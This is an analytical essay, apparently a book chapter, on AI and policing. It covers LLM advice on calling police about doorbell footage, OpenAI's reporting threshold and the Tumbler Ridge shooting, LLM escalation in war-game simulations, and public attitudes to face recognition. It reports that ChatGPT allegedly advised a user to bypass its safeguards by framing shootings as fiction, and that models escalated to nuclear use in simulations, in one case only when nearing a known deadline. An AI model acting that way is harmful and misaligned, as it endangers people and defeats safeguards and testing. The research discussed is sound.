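If preventing a killing is worth 999 wrongful police visits, the member of staff should report anyone whose chance of killing is above one in 1,000. This very low threshold assumes the police would always prevent the killing. If they would prevent it only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about one in 100. The calculation also leaves out the effect on people she doesn't report. If passengers learn that the assistant calls the police, an angry man may stop telling it about his anger, and then nobody can calm him down.

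### Language models and doorbell cameras

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested how language models decide whether to recommend calling the police. They used 928 videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras, which residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had posted on Ring's neighbourhood app in 2019. Each video lasted less than a minute and showed one person. Paid annotators labelled 39.4% of the videos as showing a theft or a break-in. In the rest, the person waited at the door, walked away or talked to the resident.

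The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten still frames from each video. They asked each model three times whether a crime was happening and, in separate prompts, three times whether the police should be called.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening, all videos | 0.5% | 0% | about 12% |
| Advised calling the police, videos with no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

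GPT-4's figures leave out its refusals, and it refused the question about the police roughly four times in five.

Calling the police before a crime has happened can make sense, for instance when a man is peering through windows at 3 am. But the three models' advice often had little to do with what the person was doing. Other things being equal, Claude was less likely to advise calling the police about someone breaking into a car than about someone waiting at a front door. All three models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to advise a call at night.

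The models' answers also differed from one another. GPT-4 and Claude gave different kinds of answer (yes, no or ambiguous) for 76.8% of the videos, and even the closest pair, GPT-4 and Gemini, differed on 30.4%. Each model usually gave the same answer when the researchers asked again, so most of the disagreement wasn't random. A household that installed one of these models would get that model's standard for calling the police, probably without knowing what the standard was.

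The effect of the neighbourhood is harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues matched each video's location to census data but didn't tell the models the location. When a video showed no crime, each model advised calling the police about equally often in mostly white neighbourhoods and elsewhere. When it did show a crime, Gemini advised a call 64.7% of the time in mostly white neighbourhoods and 51.8% elsewhere. But after the researchers adjusted for the activity, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to advise a call in whiter neighbourhoods. GPT-4's estimated likelihood of advising a call was 31 percentage points lower in an area with only white residents than in one with none, though this estimate is based on only the 257 videos for which it gave an answer.

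In neighbourhoods where white people were a minority, Claude advised calling the police for 45.4% of the videos that showed a crime and 45.1% of those that didn't, so it did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Dark skin did not make any of the models more likely to advise a call, so a company that tested only for bias by skin tone would have found nothing wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers concentrated on that bias because it was already well known.

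Jain and colleagues tested model versions from late 2023 and early 2024, which the companies have since replaced, so the percentages don't describe current models. The prompt's description of "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" may also have encouraged suspicion. The study had no human comparison, although the researchers doubt that residents would call the police as often as Gemini and Claude advised.

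The mix of videos matters even more. People tend to post footage that worries them, and almost two-fifths of these videos showed a crime. An ordinary doorbell might record 1,000 visitors a year, only one of them a thief. At its rate of 11.9%, GPT-4 would advise calling the police about 119 harmless people. The true number would probably be lower, since a typical courier looks less suspicious than the people in the posted videos, but even a tenth of that would be about one person a month.

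### What to do once the police are involved

Police forces have also begun to use language models to help the officer who takes the call find the correct procedure. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 75 questions drawn from Korean police manuals. The models were asked to respond as an officer preparing for a shift, without access to the manuals. The manuals' own answers scored 3.88 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.06 for Gemini, 2.83 for Claude and 2.69 for GPT-4.

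The models' answers scored only 0.13 points below the manuals' for readability, but 1.38 points below for factual accuracy. This is dangerous for a busy officer, who can see that an answer is clear but may not have time to check it. Lee and colleagues also found answers that contained no errors but left out warnings about legal risks, such as making an unlawful arrest. The models did particularly badly on the questions about emergency calls, although there were only three.

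The scores probably exaggerate the gap. Language models that were given the manual's answer did much of the marking, and their marks agreed only moderately with those of police experts. A model that could look up the manuals might do much better. The evaluation also tests whether a model knows police procedure, not whether anyone should have called the police, which is the decision Jain and colleagues examined.

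### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

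In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for telling the police. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

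Imminence is a strange requirement for a company that may see a plan early. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it could have concluded that it wasn't imminent and, under the rule, not reported it. Requiring evidence of planning also excludes people who repeatedly describe violence but withhold the details.

OpenAI had relaxed its criteria by the time of the letter. Under the newer rule, a user no longer has to mention the target, method and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the June 2025 account to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation. They pass the most worrying cases on for a more detailed investigation, where mental health and behavioural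 experts help with difficult ones. A risk is easier to establish than a plan, but OpenAI notifies the police only when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has not published how many led to charges, how many concerned harmless people, which countries' police received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

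One of the two cases it cited involves a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. These dates imply that he was arrested around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200.

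The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put an innocent man in jail for almost two months, and a trial might not settle which. The lawyer's objection is good either way, because if a man writes "yes, with the knife", investigators need to know whether he was answering a question about his son or about a scene in a story.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not promised either of the two figures outsiders would need to judge its threshold for referring users to the police. These are how many referrals the police found to be baseless, and how many people hurt someone after OpenAI's staff had reviewed their accounts and decided not to refer them.

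### What the lawsuits allege

In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (2026), a column for a South Korean news site, the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon counts seven suits that victims and families filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, and another 30 filed in September by people including students and school staff. The government of British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It is asking the court to make OpenAI pay some of the costs of the attack and change how it handles conversations that may lead to violence.

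OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not tell the police. Most other claims about how it made that decision are unproven. British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a complaint that mentions two such recommendations. The Next Web (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and that some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision.

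The province also claims that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Nobody has shown this, and whether it is true depends on what the police could lawfully have done in June 2025 about a teenager who had described violence to a chatbot, and on whether a police visit then would still have made a difference the following February.

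The claimants also argue that ChatGPT was defective because its replies accepted and reinforced violent thoughts. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) mentions a magazine report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. If so, that advice could also have made her messages look less serious to a reviewer. OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help.

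Those numbers may help OpenAI defend ChatGPT's behaviour, but they weaken its case for staying silent. If a system has refused a user hundreds of times and repeatedly told them to get help, somebody should probably look at that user closely. However, it isn't clear how many of the refusals came before the ban. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret in their entirety, so more of the evidence should become public.

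### The case for a duty to warn

OpenAI argues that it has no legal duty like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a similar defence in a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but the court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates a duty to take reasonable care to protect the person in danger.

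OpenAI resembles a therapist in some ways. People tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else, partly because its makers designed it to be pleasant to talk to. And by the time the company was deciding whether to call the police, people, not just software, had read the conversations and found them serious enough for a ban.

A ban does little to protect anyone the user might hurt. The company can no longer monitor the account, and the user can open another or switch to a competitor. The police may also know things that OpenAI doesn't, such as whether there are guns in the house. When OpenAI argued that Canadian courts should hear the cases, it pointed out that they involve British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those institutions could have combined a warning with what they already knew.

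A reviewer at OpenAI also differs from a therapist, who knows the patient, can ask another question and has training in judging risk. The reviewer reads text from someone she has never met and may not be able to tell a threat from a short story. *Tarasoff* also concerned a threat to a particular woman. If a user describes shooting people at a school that he doesn't name, there is nobody to warn, although the police could still visit him.

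Jeong points out that falling short of OpenAI's own threshold doesn't prove the company had no legal duty, since a court may decide the threshold was too high. He also notes that once a company looks for dangerous conversations, a court may hold it responsible for the danger it finds. A company that never looks could face less liability, which creates a perverse incentive not to look. A badly designed duty to warn could therefore lead to fewer warnings.

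American federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover but doesn't require them to search for it, though many companies do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. This is only a limited model for reporting violent threats, because possessing an abuse image is itself a crime, whereas a violent message usually matters only for what it suggests about the future. Software can also recognise a known image much more reliably than an intention.

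### The case against routine reporting

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a killing. The company's software flags 90 of those 100, along with 0.01% of everybody else. That produces about 50,000 false alerts, or more than 550 for every correct one. Routine reporting would send every alert to the police. Under the earlier calculation, that would be justified if the police always stopped the killer, because more than one in 1,000 flagged users is dangerous. If the police stopped only one killer in ten, routine reporting would not be justified unless reviewers first narrowed the list.

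The people an AI system reports would include novelists, frightened teenagers and patients with violent intrusive thoughts, which distress the people who have them but rarely lead them to harm anyone. Some would get a polite visit. Others might meet armed officers, lose their jobs or spend weeks in custody. The harm also depends on where they live. In a country that jails dissidents, reporting someone's anger at the president could put that person in far more danger than the anger poses to anyone.

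Users who know that the company reports them would change what they write. Reporting may discourage some people from planning violence with a chatbot, but it would also discourage people who want help to control themselves, and those are the conversations in which a suggestion to see a doctor might do some good. Someone who intends to kill can move to a model that runs on his own computer, where no company sees the conversation.

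Privacy law can also discourage reporting. Jeong explains that South Korea has no statute requiring private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime, and that a company that volunteers a user's conversations may have to prove that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger. The company could then be sued for reporting or for staying silent, and would probably set its reporting threshold according to which lawsuit it feared more.

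The June 2025 decision also looks easier in hindsight than it was, because everyone now knows what that account's user did. The reviewers had to compare the account with others that looked similar at the time, and OpenAI hasn't published how many there were. Reporting all of them to the police would have been a small burden if there were 20, but the police could hardly have investigated 20,000 properly.

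These arguments count heavily against reporting whatever the software flags, but much less against a duty to report that begins after a trained person has read the conversation and believes the user may seriously hurt someone. Such a duty shouldn't depend on the attack being imminent, as Tumbler Ridge illustrates. It should require the company to send both sides of the conversation and record who decided and why. Protection from liability for honest mistakes would reduce the temptation to report everyone or to stop looking.

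OpenAI also has options between banning a user and calling the police. It can alert parents if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and it has announced a feature that lets adults choose someone to receive similar alerts. A relative or friend can then check on the user without involving armed police. Such alerts would have been a poor safeguard at Tumbler Ridge, where the killer's mother and brother were the first to die.

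### Escalation in war games

In a military crisis there is no police force to call, and the other side responds to each step with one of its own. Rules for armed robots, such as Arkin's governor, limit each attack but don't settle how strongly a country should respond to a threat. Several research groups have used simulations to find out what language models would choose.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight invented nations. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

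All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began peacefully. The nations tended to build up their weapons in response to one another. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most extreme behaviour came from GPT-4-Base, a version without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." It would be unwise for an army to take advice from that version, but its behaviour suggests that much of the other models' restraint came from their later training.

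The researchers measured escalation with a score that gave 60 points to a nuclear action, 28 to other violent escalation and −2 to de-escalation. With these weights, it takes 30 de-escalatory actions to offset one nuclear action. The weighting is hard to dispute as a moral judgement, but a few violent turns can dominate a model's average score.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for advice on 400 scenarios written by experts, and changed which country was making the decision. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation less often than models such as Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

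A good adviser might treat the United States and Russia differently because the United States has more allies to defend. But if the scenario already contains all the relevant facts, the country's name shouldn't change the advice. A model may have learned from decades of news and history that America intervenes, and may then recommend what America usually does as if it were what America should do. An American official would have no reason to notice this, because she would normally ask only about her own country.

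In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for military targets in a limited area. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or conceded everything its opponent wanted, although both were options.

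Payne also found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it was losing a game with a known final turn. A test without such a deadline would have made it look like the safest of the three.

### What a simulation can show

The 95% figure can't be used to estimate how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war, because Payne chose the crises, the available moves and the conditions for winning, and 21 games between three models are a small sample. The models also faced no real consequences, and may have treated the exercise as a strategy game or a thriller. Both are common in their training text, and leaders in them seldom back down. People also take risks in war games that they might not take in office, so the result would be more informative if compared with the choices of experienced officers in the same scenarios.

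A simulation can still show that a model is capable of a particular choice. One unprovoked nuclear strike in a thousand games would be a good reason not to let that model launch anything without human approval, even if nobody knew how often it would order such a strike in reality. Simulations also help isolate causes. If researchers change only the deadline or the country's name and the model's advice changes, they have found something that influences the model, and a defence ministry can check for it before relying on the advice.

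The war games leave out the person who would normally receive the model's advice. A president might ignore a model that recommends a nuclear strike, or might treat the recommendation as support for a strike he already favored. Researchers could study this by giving the same crisis to two groups of officers, one with a model's advice and one without, and comparing how far each group escalates.

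## How views of surveillance differ between societies

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2019) argues that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting it came from, a theory she calls contextual integrity. For example, a patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness, but not to tell her employer. The theory also explains why some passengers object to a camera on a station concourse, even though anyone there can see their faces. These norms can vary between cultures, so the theory helps to describe exactly where two societies differ.

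Nissenbaum describes every flow with five parameters. For a woman crossing the concourse of the invented station, they might look like this:

| Parameter | Another passenger sees her | A police camera scans her |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman, by showing her face | The woman, by showing her face |
| Recipient | A stranger | The police |
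| Information type | What she looks like | Whether she is on the watchlist |
| Transmission principle (the conditions of the flow) | She can look back, and the stranger soon forgets her | She can't see who is watching, and the software checks everyone |

People who defend the cameras because she is "in public" are considering only the first two rows. Nissenbaum points out that a camera removes reciprocity, because people can no longer see who is watching them. Changing a single parameter can cause outrage. If the police passed their alerts to immigration officers, only the recipient would change, but many passengers who accept a search for violent offenders would object.

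Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, but she accepts that breaking one can be justified. She asks whose interests the new practice serves, which moral and political values it affects, and whether it helps or harms the purpose of the setting. Doctors keep secrets partly because patients who fear exposure may lie or stay away, which can endanger their own health and other people's. A station's purpose is to let people travel. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, in which 4% said they would completely avoid a public area where police were using live face recognition. Another 17% said they would consider avoiding it or spend less time there. If live face recognition kept even some of these people away from a station, the station would serve its purpose less well.

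The weak point of Nissenbaum's theory is that it relies on established norms, which may have become established because they suited powerful people. She accepts this, and hopes her three questions can be used to expose the "tyranny of convention" where it exists.

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025) uses Nissenbaum's theory to estimate how many false alarms people in Finland would accept when software screens travellers for criminals. The 1,550 respondents read about 200 passengers, some wrongly flagged by the software, and chose between catching criminals and protecting innocent passengers' privacy. From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers. The difference fits the theory, since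 only the setting had changed. But at the station, the rate for air travel would mean about 12,900 false alarms a day, compared with about 100 at the lower threshold.

It is hard to believe that Finns want this. Someone who always puts security first would have given the same answer however many false alarms there were. Whether the software had caught four criminals or none also made no detectable difference, although a judgement about proportionality should depend on that. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, and they wonder whether people can take account of privacy harms to others. Only about 2% of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland.

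### Three kinds of traffic camera

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, asked people in China, Europe and the United States to rate three kinds of traffic surveillance. With conventional cameras, human operators watch the footage and report accidents. With AI cameras, software detects accidents and traffic violations and identifies the vehicles and pedestrians involved, and officers act on its reports. The third system adds public shaming, using face recognition to put offenders' faces, names and ID details on a roadside screen. China has used screens like this against jaywalkers.

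The researchers received 720 responses and analysed 601, about 200 from each region. Each person rated all three systems on a scale from 1 to 7, answering four questions each about capability, risk, transparency and acceptance. These were the average scores for acceptance, adjusted for age and gender:

| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
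| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

People in China, Europe and the United States felt much the same about conventional cameras. Adding AI lowered acceptance by about one point in Europe and the United States but made almost no difference in China. Adding shaming lowered it by another point in Europe, half a point in the United States and a quarter of a point in China. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that conventional cameras were the favourite in every region, but AI cameras scored higher in China, though by too little to be meaningful.

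European and American respondents thought the AI cameras were riskier and less capable than conventional ones. Chinese respondents rated the two about equally on risk and capability. So people in the three regions may have disagreed about what the AI would do as well as whether they would want it.

Wang and colleagues recruited people through online platforms and by asking participants to pass the survey on, so the averages may not represent any of the three populations. The shaming system also combined face recognition, the release of personal details and a public screen, so the survey can't show which of these features respondents disliked.

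### Face recognition in four countries

In *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) found a similar order in an earlier, larger survey. They questioned 6,633 internet users in August and September 2019 and analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of face recognition.

| | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept face recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
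| Oppose it in general | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept its use by government | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |

For police cameras, the bottom row matters more than the top row, which people usually quote. The gap between China and Germany shrank from 29 points to 13 when the question was about government. Many Chinese respondents were probably thinking of their phones, since 78% had come across face recognition there. Chinese respondents were also wary of companies, and only 17% accepted private firms as providers of the technology, compared with 30% of Americans.

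Respondents in different countries may have had different technologies in mind. A fifth of the German respondents reported seeing face recognition in streets and railway stations, although only one station in the country had tried it. They had probably seen ordinary cameras.

Question wording also matters within a country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, cites a 2024 American study in which fewer than a quarter of respondents trusted the government's use of face recognition. People can accept a technology without trusting whoever runs it, so this result doesn't necessarily mean American opinion has hardened since 2019.

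### Fear, experience and habit

Kostka and colleagues promised anonymity, but they can't rule out that some Chinese respondents gave false answers for fear of the state. Fear alone doesn't explain the pattern, though. Frightened people would presumably express the most support for the government's own use of the technology, yet acceptance in China fell when the question mentioned government. In the traffic survey, Chinese respondents were also no keener than Europeans on conventional cameras, which the authorities run too.

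A list experiment could measure the effect of fear on survey answers. Researchers would show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half would get the same question with a fifth statement added, "I accept police face recognition". If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, the difference of 0.5 would mean that about half the respondents accept it, and almost nobody would have revealed their own view.

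Censorship can also change what people sincerely believe, and a list experiment wouldn't detect that. The Chinese government has used face recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Someone who has never been able to read about this may sincerely approve of the cameras. In the four-country survey, Chinese respondents were the least likely to associate face recognition with discrimination.

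Views also differ widely within a country. NatCen, a British social research organisation, found that 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police use of face recognition, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. Among people on the left, 63% were worried that it could lead to false accusations, compared with 45% on the right. In the Home Office survey, 64% of people supported police use of the technology, but support ranged from 81% among those who trusted the police completely to 30% among those who didn't trust them at all.

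Kostka and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between belonging to an ethnic minority and acceptance in any of the four countries. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they put all minorities in one group and compared people who held the same beliefs about privacy and discrimination. If Black people in Britain object to face recognition because they expect discrimination, comparing them with white people who also expect it will hide the difference.

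Wang and colleagues suggest that habit might explain why people everywhere accept conventional cameras. But habit doesn't seem to have made people more accepting of face recognition so far. Kostka and colleagues found that people who often encountered it in public were no more likely to accept it in China, Britain or the United States, and were less likely to in Germany. According to Policing Insight, almost 80% of 1,001 people in England and Wales in January 2026 were comfortable with police using face recognition to find people on watchlists. The University of Reading reports 79% for the same question in 2020, in a UK-wide sample. Over those six years, the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%.

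Even if habit did produce acceptance, that acceptance would be a poor justification for installing cameras, because a government could install them against everyone's wishes, wait ten years and then cite a survey showing support. But people may instead grow comfortable because the harms they feared never happened, which would be a good reason to accept the cameras. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people what they know about how the police have used the cameras.

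### Privacy that belongs to a group

Surveys like these treat privacy as something each person has and can give up. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, New Zealand and Jamaica, about what AI ethics terms mean in their cultures. Participants described privacy as collective and relational, something families and communities decide together with everyone's reputation in mind. One said of Māori culture in New Zealand that "we talk about us, rather than I". The interviews also included the remark that privacy laws recognise only the individual.

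The evidence is thin. Fourteen experts can't represent ten countries, as the researchers acknowledge, and none of them was based in China. The paper attributes the remark about Māori culture to a participant listed under Bangladesh, so either the label is wrong or the speaker was an outsider.

Still, the idea of collective privacy covers harms that an individual view misses. When a screen shows a jaywalker's face and name, his parents and children may share the shame, although they did nothing wrong. A court that recognised collective privacy could also count the harm to a whole crowd, which the Court of Appeal declined to do in Ed Bridges's case. But a family's say over information can give it power over its members. A woman leaving a violent husband, for example, may need to hide her journey from relatives who would claim a say over that information.

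Wang and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist societies may accept surveillance as a common good. But Oguine and colleagues' participants appealed to collective values when they asked for better protection. If collectivism can explain both attitudes, it is a weak basis for predicting either. Western arguments for privacy can also appeal to collective values, as when Nissenbaum argues that patients' privacy protects other people's health.

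### Should each system follow local values?

People sometimes conclude from such differences that a surveillance system should follow the values of the place where it operates. The full argument needs more steps than that:

1. Societies disagree about which surveillance is acceptable.
2. No society's view is more correct than another's.
3. If no view is more correct, nobody should impose one society's view on another.
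4. Each system should therefore follow the values of the society that uses it.

The surveys support the first step, but some of the disagreement seems to be about facts. In all four countries that Kostka and colleagues surveyed, people who expected face recognition to violate privacy were less likely to accept it, and people who thought it reliable were more likely to. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2023) studied the same countries again, and Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance* reports that concern for privacy was the common factor behind approval or rejection in all of them. If a German and a Chinese respondent both want safety and privacy but disagree about what the cameras do, better information might bring their views closer together.

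The second step doesn't follow from the first. Societies have disagreed about slavery, and few people now think both sides were right. One side in a disagreement may be badly informed or may profit from the practice it defends.

In 1972, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a problem with the third step, that no society should impose its views on others. This is itself a moral rule for all societies. If right and wrong depend entirely on local values, a society that values imposing its views on others does nothing wrong by imposing them.

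A better version of the argument drops the second step and is based on self-government. The people who live under a system should decide on it, even if they decide badly, because they bear the consequences. This is a good reason for a foreign supplier not to choose the watchlist policy for someone else's railway. But people govern themselves only if they can find out what the cameras do, criticise their use and vote out whoever installed them. The argument therefore supports free speech and fair elections even in countries whose governments reject both.

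It is still unclear whose values count as local. The customer for a police system is usually a government, so a supplier who asks what local people want will get the government's answer. In a country that jails its critics, nobody can check whether that answer reflects what people want.

If 64% of people support police face recognition, following local values could mean following that majority, although the false alerts may fall mostly on people outside it. Similarly, a majority's acceptance of the tracking of Uyghurs doesn't count as consent from Uyghurs. Following the values of a smaller area doesn't solve this, because every city and neighbourhood has its own minority, and a station's passengers come from many places.

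### A common minimum and the charge that it is Western

The main alternative is a minimum standard of human rights that applies everywhere. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family or home. More than 170 countries have joined it. China has signed but not ratified it. At the station, such a minimum would plausibly rule out a watchlist based on religion or peaceful protest, and give anyone the police wrongly stopped a way to complain. Societies could still make different choices about whether the cameras may look for shoplifters.

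Critics object that the minimum is Western. An academic in Zambia who took part in Oguine and colleagues' study complained that whatever "aligns with Western values" counts as good and that outsiders then tell Africans what human rights are. The complaint has some historical support, since much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948.

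The history is more mixed than that. The drafters in 1948 included Peng Chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, and many newly independent countries took part in adopting the 1966 treaty. In any case, where an idea came from doesn't decide whether it is right. People outside the West also use these rights against their own governments. In India, a retired judge, K. S. Puttaswamy, challenged the national biometric identity scheme. The government argued that the constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy, but in 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court unanimously held that it did. They also rejected the claim that privacy matters only to an elite.

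The charge has more force against the way people interpret the minimum. Participants in Oguine and colleagues' study objected that companies and institutions elsewhere decide what values such as privacy and fairness mean, but they mostly didn't reject the values themselves. The researchers want future work to balance local interpretations with shared human rights. One participant gave the example of AI systems that fail to respect women who cover their faces for religious or cultural reasons. A company could satisfy a general ban on religious discrimination, as its lawyers interpret it, and still sell a camera system that treats every covered face as suspicious. Women who wear a veil would probably notice the problem at once, and the company could find such women as easily in London as in Dhaka.

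## Whose values end up in a system

Particular people make the choices that determine how a camera system behaves, often without consulting surveys of what people think about surveillance. Anyone with enough access could trace those choices. For a home camera that alerts its owner to anything abnormal, someone lists the kinds of events that count as abnormal, and others label example videos. The manufacturer chooses the default settings, which the owner may change. If a language model interprets the pictures, its training determines how it handles cases the instructions don't cover.

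### What counts as abnormal at home

For *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,203 clips from home cameras to test how well language models spot abnormal events. The University of Washington and Wyze, which sells such cameras, conducted the research jointly, and the two lead authors were interns at Wyze.

The researchers accept that users differ widely over what is abnormal. To get consistent labels, they drew up a list of event types from a user study and had smart home experts refine it. The list has seven categories: wildlife, pets, babies, older children, elderly people, security, and everything else. It makes sense to ask camera owners about their own babies and pets, but much of the security category concerns other people the cameras record, such as couriers or teenagers taking a short cut. The researchers don't describe consulting them.

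Besides break-ins and theft, the security category includes "suspicious loitering", which covers people who hang around and people whose clothes deviate "from the norm". It also includes eccentric behaviour that could "alarm or frighten viewers". To find abnormal clips on YouTube, the researchers searched for phrases such as "suspicious person home", "fire damage home" and "senior unexpected fall".

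Anyone can confirm a fire or a fall by looking at the video. Calling someone a "suspicious person" depends on an observer's reaction, and listing that label alongside fires and falls presents the reaction as a fact about the person. An alarm can bring help to an old woman who has fallen, while flagging a man for his unusual clothes can only cause him trouble. An overall accuracy score hides this difference because a model gets the same credit for matching the annotators' suspicions as for detecting a fire.

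The annotators labelled each clip without seeing its original title, a good precaution because a title like "creepy man at my door" would have swayed them. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models tested, drafted the descriptions and the reasons for each label, which the annotators then corrected.

If the annotators couldn't agree on a clip, they labelled it "vague abnormal", and the scoring counted it as abnormal. There was no "vague normal" label. The label covered 91 clips, about one in seven of those counted as abnormal, and a model that judged them normal was marked wrong. In the researchers' best method, GPT-4o condensed the list into ten rules, and the model under test flagged any clip that matched one. With these rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 51 of the 91 disputed clips, compared with 15 when it got only a short question. Zhao and colleagues count this as an improvement in accuracy,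 although it mostly means that the model treated more of the disputed clips as abnormal, as they had.

GPT-4o also changed the list while shortening it. The original grouped unusual clothes with loitering, but the tenth rule lists them right after "attempting forced entry". Probably nobody meant to suggest that odd clothes resemble a burglary. Another rule treats any pet outdoors without its owner as abnormal, which would produce alerts all day in places where cats normally go out alone.

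How a vendor words its default question can matter as much as its list. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 26% of the abnormal clips when the researchers asked whether a clip contained any anomalies, and 62% when they asked whether the situation was normal. These percentages are out of date because the companies have since replaced all the commercial models in the test, but a household would still have no reason to suspect that the wording of a hidden question affects how often its camera raises the alarm.

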